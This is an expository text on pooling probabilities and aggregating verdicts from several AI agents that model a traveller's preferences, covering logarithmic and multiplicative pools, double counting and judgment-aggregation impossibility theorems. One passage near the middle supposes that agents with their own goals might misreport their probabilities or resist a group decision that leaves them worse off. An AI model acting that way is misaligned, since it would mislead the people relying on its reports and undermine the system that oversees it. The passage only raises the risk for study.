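The best-known argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is externally Bayesian. The proof takes one line of algebra. Let L(h) be the likelihood of some new evidence under hypothesis h. Each agent's updated probability is P<sub>i</sub>(h)L(h), apart from a constant that disappears in the rescaling. Pooling the updated probabilities gives something proportional to

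$$\prod_i \big(P_i(h)\,L(h)\big)^{w_i} = \Big(\prod_i P_i(h)^{w_i}\Big)\, L(h)^{w_1 + \dots + w_n} = \Big(\prod_i P_i(h)^{w_i}\Big)\, L(h)$$

The right-hand side is the old pool multiplied by the likelihood, which is what we get by pooling first and updating afterwards. The proof works because the weights sum to one, so the likelihood has an exponent of one.

Ana's remark about layovers had likelihoods of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. If the system pools first, it multiplies the pooled probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 by these likelihoods to get 0.06, 0.24 and 0.20, which rescale to 0.12, 0.48 and 0.40. If the agents update first, the square roots of the products of their updated probabilities are about 0.08, 0.33 and 0.27, which rescale to the same values. The system can therefore process the remark once or let every agent process it, and nobody can change the booking by controlling when the remark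 arrives.

*LLM-Prior* cites a proof that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule, but that result needs further assumptions. Dietrich and List point out that a logarithmic pool can be externally Bayesian even if its weights depend on the agents' probabilities, provided that evidence everyone receives never changes the weights. They consider the extra axioms that require fixed weights technical and not compelling in themselves.

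Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses, so their opinions on today's race start with equal weight. Daniel thinks it very likely that the horse Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read that Sugar won. It seems natural to give Daniel more weight from now on, but external Bayesianity forbids it. The same could apply to Ana's agents, since agent 2 had found her remark more probable than agent 1 did. One remark is weak evidence about which agent understands her better, but after fifty remarks, a system that still used equal weights would be ignoring evidence it should use.

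The guarantee also requires the agents to agree about what the evidence means. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, stress that it holds only when everyone uses the same likelihoods. If Ana's two agents interpret her remark differently, the algebra above shows that updating before pooling is equivalent to updating the pool on a weighted geometric average of their interpretations. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) models networks of agents that share their interpretations as well as their beliefs, pooling both beliefs and likelihoods logarithmically. In this model, when one of the hypotheses is true, sharing interpretations is never better than sharing beliefs alone, and it does harm when the agents observe different data.

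### Vetoes

Suppose again that Ana has told agent 1 that speed doesn't matter to her, so agent 1 gives B a probability of zero. The linear pool still gave B 0.35. A logarithmic pool gives B zero as long as agent 1 has any weight, however confident agent 2 is. Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo call this the veto effect in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Later evidence can't raise B's probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing probability and the product stays at zero.

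The veto protects Ana if agent 1 understood her, since agent 2 can't get an expensive flight booked just by being confident. If she was talking about a different trip, the veto removes what may be the right answer, and her later complaints about layovers can't restore it. If every hypothesis gets a zero from some agent, the pool is undefined. Theorists usually avoid this by requiring all probabilities to be positive.

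A designer can do the same by setting a minimum probability, but the result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. If agent 1 must give B at least 0.01, and reports 0.74, 0.01 and 0.25, the pooled probability of B is 0.16. If the minimum is 0.0001 and agent 1 moves the difference to A, the pooled probability of B falls to 0.02. Setting the minimum therefore amounts to judging how often agent 1 is wrong when it claims to be certain.

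One measure of distance explains why the two pools treat zeros so differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution Q to a distribution P is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_h P(h) \log \frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) is infinite if P gives some probability to a hypothesis that Q gives zero. As Lee and colleagues show, the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of D(pool ‖ agent), so it must give zero probability to any hypothesis that an agent has ruled out. The linear pool minimises the weighted sum of D(agent ‖ pool), so it must give some probability to every hypothesis that an agent considers possible.

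### The multiplicative pool

The logarithmic pool suits agents that have seen the same evidence. It underweights evidence that only one agent has seen, because it raises that evidence's likelihood ratio to the power of the agent's weight. Suppose one of ten equally weighted agents finds an email that is a thousand times more probable if Ana wants speed than if she wants to save money. The pool multiplies the odds that she wants speed rather than savings by the tenth root of a thousand, which is about two.

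The multiplicative pool uses such evidence in full. It multiplies the agents' probabilities without taking roots and corrects for the prior p that they share:

$$P(h) = c\, \frac{P_1(h) \times \dots \times P_n(h)}{p(h)^{\,n-1}}$$

Both of Ana's agents started with a probability of one third on each hypothesis, so the correction makes no difference. The products are 0.035, 0.035 and 0.0625, which rescale to about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The middling flight now has an expected utility of 6.8.

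We can check this against what a single agent would conclude from both files. Agent 1's booking had likelihoods of 0.84, 0.06 and 0.30, and agent 2's had 0.06, 0.84 and 0.30. Multiplying them gives 0.0504, 0.0504 and 0.09, which also rescale to 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The multiplicative pool therefore gives the same answer as combining all the evidence, without the agents having to share their files.

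Dietrich and List derive the rule from an axiom they call individualwise Bayesianity, which requires the same result whether one agent learns something before pooling or the group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy it. To see how the rule follows, let P<sub>0</sub> be the pool when every agent starts with equal probabilities. If agent 1 then receives evidence whose likelihoods equal the numbers in P<sub>1</sub>, Bayes' rule moves agent 1 from equal probabilities to P<sub>1</sub>. By the axiom, the same evidence must also multiply the pool by P<sub>1</sub>. Repeating this for every agent gives P<sub>0</sub> × P<sub>1</sub> × … × P<sub>n</sub>, rescaled. If no agent has learned anything beyond the shared prior p, the pool should equal p, which makes P<sub>0</sub> proportional to 1/p<sup>n−1</sup>.

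Multiplicative pooling can assign a conclusion a higher probability than any member does. This lets a doctor who is 97% sure about a dosage become more confident on hearing that a colleague is 96% sure. If they started from even odds and have independent evidence, the pooled probability is 99.9%. Multiplicative pooling does not preserve unanimity, but Dietrich and List find that property compelling only for agents with the same information. Agents who reach the same conclusion from different evidence know more as a group than any of them does alone.

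The rule requires the agents' evidence to be independent given the hypothesis, as well as private. This means that if we knew what Ana wanted, learning about one booking would not help us predict the other. If she made both bookings in a month when she was short of money, they are not independent, even though each agent saw only one of them. Dietrich and List note that their axiom is no longer compelling in such cases. Multiplication also gives very bad results when an agent's model of the principal is false.

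### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two agents are estimating whether Ana wants a refundable ticket, and the prior is one half. Each agent has a signal that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Both signals indicate yes, so both agents report 0.8.

If 500 of 1,000 travellers want a refundable ticket and the signals are independent, both signals indicate yes for 320 of those 500 (0.8 × 0.8) and for 20 of the other 500 (0.2 × 0.2). Of the 340 travellers with two yes signals, 320 want a refundable ticket, so the right probability is 0.94. In odds, each signal contributes a factor of 4, and together they give 16 to 1.

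Now suppose both agents got their signal from the same conversation. The signals always match, so both indicate yes for 400 of the travellers who want a refundable ticket and 100 of those who don't. The right probability is therefore 400/500, or 0.80. The agents report the same two numbers as in the previous case, so no rule that uses only the reports can give the right probability in both cases. A logarithmic pool gives 0.80 in both, and a multiplicative pool gives 0.94.

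Double counting is an especially easy mistake to make with AI agents, because they are easy to copy. If someone runs agent 1 twice on the same file, the product for A becomes 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.05, and the multiplicative pool shifts from 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47 to 0.59, 0.04 and 0.37. The system books the cheap flight instead of the middling one, although nobody has learned anything new about Ana. A linear or logarithmic pool doesn't change if the two copies split agent 1's weight.

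Ana's remark about layovers causes the same problem, since both agents heard it. If both update on it and the system multiplies the results, the remark's likelihood is squared. B then gets 0.57, and the system books the fast flight. If the remark is counted once, B gets 0.42, C gets 0.47, and the system books the middling flight. Multiplicative rules in general are externally Bayesian for evidence that only rules hypotheses out, because squaring a likelihood of zero or one doesn't change it. Elkin and Pettigrew list the property without this restriction, but it fails for a remark like Ana's, which only makes some hypotheses more probable than others.

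Pooling can also count a shared prior more than once. Suppose ten agents all start with a probability of 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C, perhaps because they come from models that assume people want the cheapest option. None of them has learned anything about Ana. If the system multiplies their probabilities without the correction, the odds of A against B rise from 2:1 to 1,024:1, and A's probability rises to 0.998. The correction divides the product by the prior to the ninth power, which restores A's probability to 0.5.

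When the priors differ, Dietrich and List suggest using both multiplicative and logarithmic pooling. The system divides each agent's probabilities by that agent's own prior, which leaves only the agent's private information, and multiplies the results together. It then multiplies by a group prior, which is a logarithmic pool of the agents' priors. A logarithmic pool is suitable for these priors because they all reflect the same background information. In *LLM-Prior*, however, each agent writes its prior from its own local context. To the extent that those contexts hold independent information, a logarithmic pool understates the agents' combined information. In either case the system needs the priors, which language models do not usually report with their probabilities.

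### Partial overlap

Most agents that serve the same person will share some evidence. Suppose both of Ana's agents have read a message that suggests she wants a refundable ticket, and such messages are right 80% of the time. Each agent also has a private signal that is right 75% of the time, and both private signals point the other way. Each agent multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 1 to 3 and gets 4 to 3, so it reports a probability of 0.57 that she wants a refundable ticket. Combining all the evidence gives odds of 4 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 4 to 9, which is a probability of 0.31, so she probably doesn't want one. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 0.57, and multiplicative pooling gives 0.64, which is even further from 0.31.

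Tammet and colleagues simulated reports from two agents, each combining one shared and one private observation, with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.75. They raised both agents' odds to the same power and then multiplied them. A power of 0.5 gives the logarithmic pool, and a power of 1 gives the multiplicative pool. The best power was 0.6, but no power came close to the right answer in every case, because the correction needed depends on what each observation was.

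The system can correct this by finding out what probability the shared message alone would justify and using that as the prior in the multiplicative pool. Here it would multiply the two agents' odds, 4/3 and 4/3, and divide by the shared message's odds of 4, which gives the correct odds of 4 to 9. This works for two agents with one common body of evidence. If agents 1 and 2 share some evidence and agents 2 and 3 share other evidence, Dietrich and List say that a more complicated, recursive rule is necessary.

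*Split the Labor* (2026) offers a rougher method for when the overlap isn't known exactly. It uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much more often a source asserts a claim when it is true than when it is false. If a source asserts 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its assertion multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3.5. Its silence, when it had the chance to speak, multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The method groups dependent sources into blocks and shrinks each block's contribution by a set factor. With a factor of one half, two identical sources count as one. The method also assumes that the presence of a stated reason is uninformative about whether a claim is true. The paper acknowledges that this is probably wrong, because a source is more likely to give a well-grounded reason when one exists. As a result, the pooled probabilities are too cautious.

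Designers can also control the overlap in agents' evidence from the start. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes InfoDelphi, a panel of forecasting agents. The system ranks documents by relevance, gives some to every agent, and divides the rest so that each agent's private set includes both strong and weak documents. The agents then exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but never their probabilities. This discussion changes which pooling rule is right. Before it, the agents hold separate evidence, so a system could multiply their probabilities. Once every agent has read every document, multiplying would count each document several times.

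### Treating the reports as data

In principle, one method covers all these cases. The system treats what the agents report as evidence like any other and applies Bayes' rule to it:

$$P(h \mid \text{reports}) \propto P(h) \times P(\text{reports} \mid h)$$

Statisticians call this supra-Bayesian pooling. It needs a model of how probable each combination of reports is under each hypothesis. Suppose Ana's agents have read the same conversation half the time and have independent signals the other half, but the system can't tell which. If she wants a refundable ticket, the probability that both agents report 0.8 for yes is 0.72, the average of 0.80 and 0.64. If she doesn't, that probability is 0.12, the average of 0.20 and 0.04. The ratio is 6 to 1, so the pooled probability is 0.86. This is slightly closer to 0.80 than to 0.94, because agreement is evidence that the agents read the same conversation.

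The familiar rules are special cases. Koliander and colleagues show that multiplicative pooling is the correct result when the agents share a prior and their observations are independent given the hypothesis. They also propose a generalised rule with one weight per agent:

$$P(h) = c\, p(h)^{\,1 - (w_1 + \dots + w_n)}\, P_1(h)^{w_1} \times \dots \times P_n(h)^{w_n}$$

This rule is the multiplicative pool when every weight is one, and the logarithmic pool when the weights sum to one, in which case the prior drops out. The rule is provably exact for a standard class of models in which the unknown quantity and the agents' errors are normally distributed, even when those errors are correlated.

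Supra-Bayesian pooling can also correct an agent that exaggerates. If agent 1 is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.9, the system learns to treat that report as 0.6. Dietrich and List object that it is unclear where such a rich model would come from and how a group could agree on it. Agreement is not a problem for Ana's system, which has only one designer. Finding the data is harder, because nobody directly observes which value hypothesis was true of a past user, whereas a weather service can compare its experts' reports with the next day's weather. A model of the agents' errors has to rely on evidence such as what users later said or chose, which the agents may have influenced.

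### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues show that reports of 0.3 and 0.8 can combine to values from 0.55 to 0.86, depending on the rule. The figure of 0.86 is the probability that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds, if their chances are 0.3 and 0.8. For two opinions about a single claim, the range across the three main pools is narrower, with 0.55 from the average, 0.57 from the equal-weight logarithmic pool and 0.63 from the multiplicative pool.

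The gaps add up when a system acts on its probabilities repeatedly, as the bettor does in the earlier simulation. This table shows how much money a bettor using each rule typically has after ten rounds, as a percentage of what a bettor who knew the right probabilities would have. The percentages follow from the average losses per round that Tammet and colleagues report.

| How the reports arise | Average | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
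| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative readings, only one of which holds | 100% | 99% | 55% |
| Independent evidence, reported accurately | 54% | 62% | 100% |
| Independent evidence, exaggerated by both agents | 90% | 100% | 44% |

In the last row, each agent reports odds of 16 to 1 when its evidence justifies only 4 to 1. The logarithmic pool is then exactly right, because the square root of 16 × 16 is 4 × 4. When agents are too cautious, forecasters correct by extremizing, which pushes the pooled odds further from even. With a shared prior of 0.3, a bettor who multiplied the odds without correcting for the prior had about 68% as much money after ten rounds as one who corrected for it.

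The logarithmic pool has the best worst case of the three rules, which makes it a reasonable choice when nobody knows how the agents' evidence is related. When the two signals that are each right 80% of the time agree, overconfidence loses the bettor more money than caution does. If the agents read the same conversation and the system multiplies their reports, the bettor has 32% of the ideal sum after ten rounds. If the agents have independent signals and the system pools their reports logarithmically, the bettor has 58%.

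For some decisions, the choice of rule makes no difference. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports on a yes-or-no question, the average, the equal-weight logarithmic pool and the uncorrected product all exceed one half exactly when the reports sum to more than one. Counting right answers at that threshold therefore can't distinguish the rules. The choice matters when one mistake is worse than the other. In one simulation, a system could have a human check an answer, at a fifth of the penalty for releasing a faulty one. With independent evidence, multiplying kept the avoidable penalty per answer to the minimum of 0.165, where releasing a faulty answer counts as 1. Using a mismatched rule could raise it to 0.182. The proof also covers only two possible answers. With three hypotheses, the rules can disagree about which is most probable, as they do about C.

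### Whether the agents benefit

Lee and colleagues offer a different kind of argument for logarithmic pooling. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it favours. The utility of an outcome to agent i is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. An agent benefits from joining a group if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the pool P than when they follow its own distribution P<sub>i</sub>:

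$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o) \log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o) \log P_i(o) > 0$$

They prove that a linear pool can never benefit every member. A linear pool is a lottery over agents, and when outcomes follow one agent's distribution, that agent's average utility is at least as high as any other's. The weighted sum of the gains therefore can't be positive, so if one agent gains, another must lose.

With only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't benefit everyone either. If agent i gives the first outcome probability x<sub>i</sub> and the pool gives it x, the agent's gain is

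$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i) \log \frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}$$

An agent therefore gains only if the pool is further than its own report in the direction it already leans. But the pool lies between the agents' reports. If the agents report 0.6 and 0.8, the pool is 0.71, so the first agent gains and the second loses. If they lean in opposite directions, both lose.

With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain. Suppose agent 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.100, 0.001 and 0.899, and agent 2 gives them 0.001, 0.100 and 0.899. The logarithmic pool gives them about 0.011, 0.011 and 0.978. Each agent loses some probability on its second choice but gains more from the extra probability on C, so its expected utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20.

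This is no evidence that the pool serves Ana better, because the calculation doesn't include her actual wishes. If she wants the cheapest flight, agent 1 alone gave that hypothesis a probability of 0.10 and the pool gives it 0.011, so both agents' expected utility rises while the system moves further from the truth. With the original pair of agents, by contrast, the logarithmic pool of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 lowers each agent's expected utility by about 0.81, because it takes probability away from the hypothesis that agent favours. That shift is a sensible response to what the other agent knows, and the agents' loss is no reason to avoid it.

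The difficulty is that Lee and colleagues' framework treats an agent's probabilities as preferences, so a hungry agent gives a high probability to outcomes in which it eats. When agent 2 gives B a probability of 0.70, it is estimating how likely Ana is to want speed, not expressing a preference that she want it.

The results become more relevant if agents acquire their own goals, as Rauba and colleagues warn they might. An agent that loses by joining a pool would then have a motive to misreport or to resist the group's decision. Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of positive weights makes every agent better off, so a designer can't rely on adjusting the weights to make those agents cooperate.

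## Yes-or-no judgments and the impossibility theorems

Pooling rules need probabilities, but agents often report only verdicts, such as "Ana would reject this flight". Combining verdicts by majority vote works for a single question but can fail when several questions are logically connected.

Suppose a third agent joins the other two, and a cheap night flight goes on sale. The agents give verdicts on three propositions:

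- p: Ana wants to arrive rested.
- q: The night flight would tire her.
- r: She would reject the night flight.

All the agents accept that r is true exactly when p and q are both true. They vote as follows.

| | p | q | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's verdicts are consistent, but the majority verdicts aren't. If the agents vote on p and q and the system works out r from the results, it doesn't book the flight, but if they vote only on r, it does.

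The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in 1986, as List recounts in *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009). In their example, three judges decide whether a contract forbade an action, whether the defendant did it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

This inconsistency can arise whenever the questions include three or more propositions (here p, q and "not r") that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be. When only pairs of propositions conflict, majority voting stays consistent. Any two majorities share at least one agent, who would have to hold both conflicting views, but three majorities may have no agent in common.

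Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example with economic forecasts, but it also arises with hotel bookings. Suppose the agents estimate how much Ana would pay per night, how many nights she would stay, and her total budget. Agent 1 says €60, 5 nights and €300, agent 2 says €100, 4 nights and €400, and agent 3 says €150, 2 nights and €300. The medians are €100, 4 nights and €300, but four nights at €100 cost €400. The averages are also inconsistent. They are about €103, 3.7 nights and €333, but 3.7 nights at €103 cost about €380.

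### List and Pettit's theorem

Switching from majority voting to another rule doesn't solve the problem, because List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no rule can meet four modest-looking conditions at once.

- **Universal domain.** The rule must give a result for every combination of verdicts the agents could report, as long as each agent answers every question and is consistent.
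- **Collective rationality.** The system's own verdicts must also be complete and consistent, and must include whatever follows from them.
- **Anonymity.** Only the verdicts count, so the result stays the same if two agents swap theirs.
- **Systematicity.** The system's verdict on a proposition depends only on the agents' verdicts on that proposition, and the same formula applies to every proposition.

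The theorem covers any group of two or more agents that judges two separate propositions and their conjunction, "p and q". In Ana's case, r serves as the conjunction. List and Pettit admit that real people's judgments are often incomplete or inconsistent. But the theorem still holds, because a rule that must also handle inconsistent agents has a harder task.

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together require the rule to treat propositions with equally many supporters the same way. In the table, p, q and "not r" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the rule accepts none, completeness forces it to accept both r and "not p", which is also inconsistent because r implies p.

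The proof extends to five agents if we add one that says yes to everything and one that says no to everything. This gives p, q and "not r" one more supporter each, so the argument still works. Adding more such pairs covers every larger odd number. With an even number of agents, half can accept r and half reject it, and the rule must then accept either both r and "not r" or neither.

Because the proof never mentions majorities, it also rules out requiring two thirds of the votes, or any other threshold.

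### The canonical theorem

Systematicity is the most doubtful of the four conditions, since there is no obvious reason to treat a conclusion like a premise. Later theorems therefore require only its first half, independence, under which the verdict on a proposition depends only on the agents' verdicts on that proposition. They also drop anonymity and add unanimity preservation, which requires the system to accept any proposition that all the agents accept.

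Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the theorem researchers now regard as canonical. For certain agendas (sets of questions), the only rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation are dictatorships. A dictatorship adopts one particular agent's verdicts, whatever the others report.

The agenda must have two properties. The first is technical and easy to satisfy. The agenda must contain a set of propositions that conflict only when taken all together, and negating some even number of them must make the set consistent. Ana's agenda has this property because "p, q and not r" is such a set, and negating p and q gives "not p, not q and not r", which is consistent.

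The other property, path-connectedness, is more restrictive. A chain of inferences must lead from any proposition on the agenda to any other, and each inference may use other propositions on the agenda as extra premises. For example, a chain leads from p to q through r if p and q together imply r, and r implies q.

Ana's agenda is not path-connected. From "not p" we can infer "not r", and from "not r" and p we can infer "not q", but no chain leads from a negative proposition to a positive one. Mongin makes the same point about the court, whose agenda is path-connected only if the judges also vote on the legal rule that links the premises to the verdict.

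A rule without a dictator is therefore possible for Ana. The system can accept each of p, q and r only when every agent does, and otherwise accept its negation. This is consistent because all the agents accept r exactly when they all accept both p and q. It also satisfies independence, unanimity preservation and even anonymity. The rule is a counterexample to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, which lists the court's agenda among those that force a dictatorship under these conditions. But it isn't a good rule, because given the votes in the table, the system would conclude that Ana doesn't want to arrive rested, although two of the three agents think she does.

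Her agents might also disagree about the link between the propositions. One agent might think she would accept a tiring flight if it were cheap enough. Suppose they vote on a fourth proposition, s, that r is true exactly when p and q are both true. If s is false, r is true exactly when p and q are not both true. So "not p" and "not s" together imply r, while r and s together imply p. We can now get from a negative proposition to a positive one, so the agenda is path-connected and the only remaining rules are dictatorships.

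The proof relies on the idea of a winning group. A group of agents is winning for a proposition if the system accepts that proposition whenever everyone in the group accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Path-connectedness ensures that the same groups are winning for every proposition. The even-number property ensures that a winning group is still winning when more agents join it.

Suppose that agents 1 and 2 form a winning group, and so do agents 1 and 3. In the table, agents 1 and 2 accept p, while agents 1 and 3 accept q. The system must accept both propositions, so it must also accept r. But only agent 1 accepts r, so agent 1 must be a winning group alone. By the same argument, the overlap of any two winning groups also wins.

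If we keep taking overlaps of winning groups, we reach a smallest winning group, whose members belong to every winning group. Unanimity preservation keeps it from being empty. If one of its members disagrees with all the other agents about a proposition, one side must win, because the system has to accept either the proposition or its negation. The others can't win, since every winning group includes this member. The member therefore wins alone and is the dictator.

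Arrow's theorem about rankings is a special case of an impossibility theorem about yes-or-no judgments, at least when nobody ranks two options equally. A ranking of flights amounts to a set of these judgments, such as "Ana prefers the cheap flight to the fast one". In Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century, majorities prefer the cheap flight to the middling one, the middling one to the fast one, and the fast one to the cheap one.

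### Ways out

Any rule for Ana's system has to give up at least one of the conditions.

The best-known option is to vote on the premises and derive everything else. The results are always consistent if the premises are logically independent, and complete if the premises settle every other question. This gives up independence, because the verdict on r now depends on votes about p and q. It also requires someone to decide which propositions are premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. If Ana has turned down every night flight she was offered, r might be the best supported of the three, and it would make more sense to infer p from r than r from p.

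Premise voting can even overrule a unanimous conclusion. List and Pettit's example is a workplace vote with three premises. The same can happen with Ana's agents if we add a third premise, that she would have no time to rest after landing. Suppose she would reject the flight if and only if all three premises were true, and each agent denies a different one. Every agent then concludes that she wouldn't reject it. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so the result of premise voting is that she would.

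A system that votes only on the conclusion avoids inconsistency because it produces no judgment on the premises. That may be enough to decide on one flight. It is less useful if the system has to explain the decision to Ana, or if its later choice of hotel depends on whether she wants to arrive rested.

A priority order generalises premise voting. The system takes the propositions one at a time and accepts the majority verdict unless its earlier verdicts already imply the opposite. In the order p, q, r, it accepts all three. In the order r, p, q, it rejects r, accepts p and must then reject q. In the order r, q, p, it rejects r, accepts q and must then reject p. These are the verdicts of agents 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so whoever chooses the order chooses which agent's verdicts the system adopts. The order may also be accidental. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises tax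 cuts in January and more defence spending in June, and finds in September that it has committed itself to spending cuts elsewhere. An assistant that stores its verdicts about Ana from one trip to the next could limit its later verdicts in the same way.

Supermajority rules give up completeness. If at most k propositions are needed to form a contradiction, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. Here k is 3, so each proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. Any three groups of that size share at least one agent, who would have to accept all three conflicting propositions. With three agents, more than two thirds means all of them, so in the dilemma the system reaches no verdict on p, q or r. This could be useful if the system then asks Ana. With more agents, the system may accept premises without accepting what follows from them. If seven agents out of ten accept p and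 seven accept q, as few as four may accept r.

Distance-based rules choose the consistent set of verdicts that disagrees with the agents' verdicts as few times as possible. For Ana's three agents, the result is a three-way tie. Adopting any one agent's verdicts means disagreeing with each of the others on two propositions, which makes four disagreements, and rejecting everything makes five. A larger panel may break the tie. If three agents out of seven vote like agent 1, two like agent 2 and two like agent 3, the majorities for p and q are 5 to 2, while the majority against r is only 4 to 3. The rule then overturns the narrowest majority and accepts r.

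We can also relax universal domain. Majority voting is consistent if we can line the agents up so that, for each proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side and all those who reject it on the other. The majority verdicts then match those of the agent in the middle. Ana's three agents don't fit this pattern, but they might after sharing their evidence. List and Pettit consider whether discussion could bring people's views closer together, though they cite research that casts doubt on this.

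### Accuracy of premise and conclusion voting

Since r is either true or false, we can ask which procedure gets it right more often. In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) analyse a simple model in which every agent has the same chance of being right about each premise and all errors are independent.

Suppose there are three agents, each right 70% of the time about p and 70% of the time about q. The majority is right about a given premise with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If both premises are true, premise voting reaches the right conclusion when both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784² = 0.61. In conclusion voting, each agent accepts r only if it is right about both premises, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. At least two agents do so with probability 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³ = 0.49.

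The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| What is true | Premise voting is right | Conclusion voting is right | They disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both premises | 61% | 49% | 13% |
| One premise | 83% | 89% | 6% |
| Neither premise | 95% | 98% | 2% |

The order reverses when a premise is false because premise voting accepts r more readily. Any majority for r is also a majority for p and for q, so premise voting accepts r whenever conclusion voting does, and sometimes when it doesn't. This helps when r is true and hurts when it is false. (If r needed only one of the premises to be true, premise voting would be the more reluctant procedure.)

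Premise voting also reaches some right conclusions for the wrong reasons. It judges both premises correctly only 61% of the time, whichever premises are true. When one premise is false, it reaches the right conclusion 83% of the time, but 22 of those 83 percentage points come from cases in which it misjudged at least one premise.

If p and q are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, both procedures are right about 81% of the time, so the better choice depends on which mistake is worse. Premise voting more often rejects a flight that Ana would accept, while conclusion voting more often books one that she would reject. Alabert and Farré prove that when the two error rates are weighted equally, premise voting is better for every odd number of agents and every accuracy above one half. With unequal weights, conclusion voting can be better.

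They also propose a compromise, which accepts r if the agents who accept both premises outnumber those who reject p and outnumber those who reject q. This rule is the same as conclusion voting with three or five agents but differs with seven or more.

When both premises are true and each agent is 70% accurate per premise, adding agents widens the gap between the two procedures. Each agent is right about r slightly less than half the time, so conclusion voting gets worse as the panel grows. With 101 agents, conclusion voting is right 42% of the time, while premise voting is almost always right. Conclusion voting improves with panel size only if accuracy per premise is above √0.5, or about 71%. Alabert and Farré cite List's result that, when both premises are true, the probability that the procedures disagree approaches one as the panel grows if accuracy is below this threshold, and zero if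 it is above. When a premise is false, the probability approaches zero either way.

According to a theorem in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper, if the agents are independent and competent on every question, the chance of inconsistent majority verdicts approaches zero as the number of agents grows, because the majorities approach the truth, which is consistent. But the agents must be competent on the conclusion as well as the premises, and agents that are right about each premise 70% of the time don't meet this requirement.

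The disagreement rates in the table come from a model. A search of recent preprints found no test of the dilemma on panels of language models, although such panels already vote in different ways. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses five differently worded prompts to judge whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial and takes a majority of the five overall verdicts, which is conclusion voting. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has three language models vote on each assertion separately, which could produce inconsistent results if the assertions were logically connected.

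A designer could easily measure how often the two procedures disagree by asking each model for its verdicts on the premises and the conclusion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that language models' errors are correlated, so the dilemma may be rarer than it would be if the errors were independent. With three agents, it arises only if no two give the same set of verdicts, because two that agree on everything form a majority on every question. A low count would therefore not show that the panel was accurate, since the agents could agree because they share the same errors.

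### What changes with probabilities

The dilemma looks less paradoxical if we treat the votes as evidence. Suppose again that each agent is right 70% of the time about each premise, and that p and q each start with an even chance of being true. Two votes for p and one against give it a probability of 0.70, because the vote against cancels one of the votes in favour and leaves the other. The same goes for q. The probability of r is then 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

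So p and q are each probably true, and r is very slightly more likely to be false than true, which is consistent. The inconsistency appears only when the system rounds 0.70 up to "yes" and 0.49 down to "no" and then treats the results as certain. In the three-premise example, the probability that all the premises are true is 0.34, so the agents' unanimous conclusion is probably right and the result of premise voting is probably wrong.

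Dietrich and List connect the aggregation of yes-or-no judgments with that of probabilities in the first part of their 2017 work on opinion pooling. They show that axioms of independence and consensus preservation allow only dictatorships for yes-or-no judgments on suitably connected questions, while the same kinds of axioms allow only linear pools for probabilities, as in the theorem behind averaging.

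We can see how these results fit together, though this isn't a proof, by writing "yes" as a probability of 1 and "no" as 0. A weighted average of ones and zeros is usually a fraction, which is a valid probability but not a yes-or-no judgment. The only weighted average that always produces a one or a zero is a dictatorship, which gives all the weight to one agent.

If we average the three agents' votes in this way, p and q get 2/3 each and r gets 1/3. These numbers are coherent because they describe an equal chance that each agent is right about everything. But they are not the best estimate if the agents have independent evidence, for the reasons that apply to any linear pool. Multiplicative pooling would give the 0.49 above if each agent reported a probability of 0.70 for each premise it accepts and 0.30 for each it rejects.

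The premise-based approach also works better with probabilities than with yes-or-no judgments. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) proposes pooling the probabilities of basic propositions first and using the results to constrain the rest. Independence is more plausible for basic propositions, because an agent's opinion about r may follow from its opinions about p and q. With a unanimity condition and suitable logical connections between the premises, this approach leads to linear pooling on the premises, whereas analogous conditions for yes-or-no judgments lead to dictatorship. In Ana's case, the system would average the votes and give p and q a probability of 2/3 each. If it also judged p and q to be independent, it would give r a probability of 4/9 instead of 1/3.

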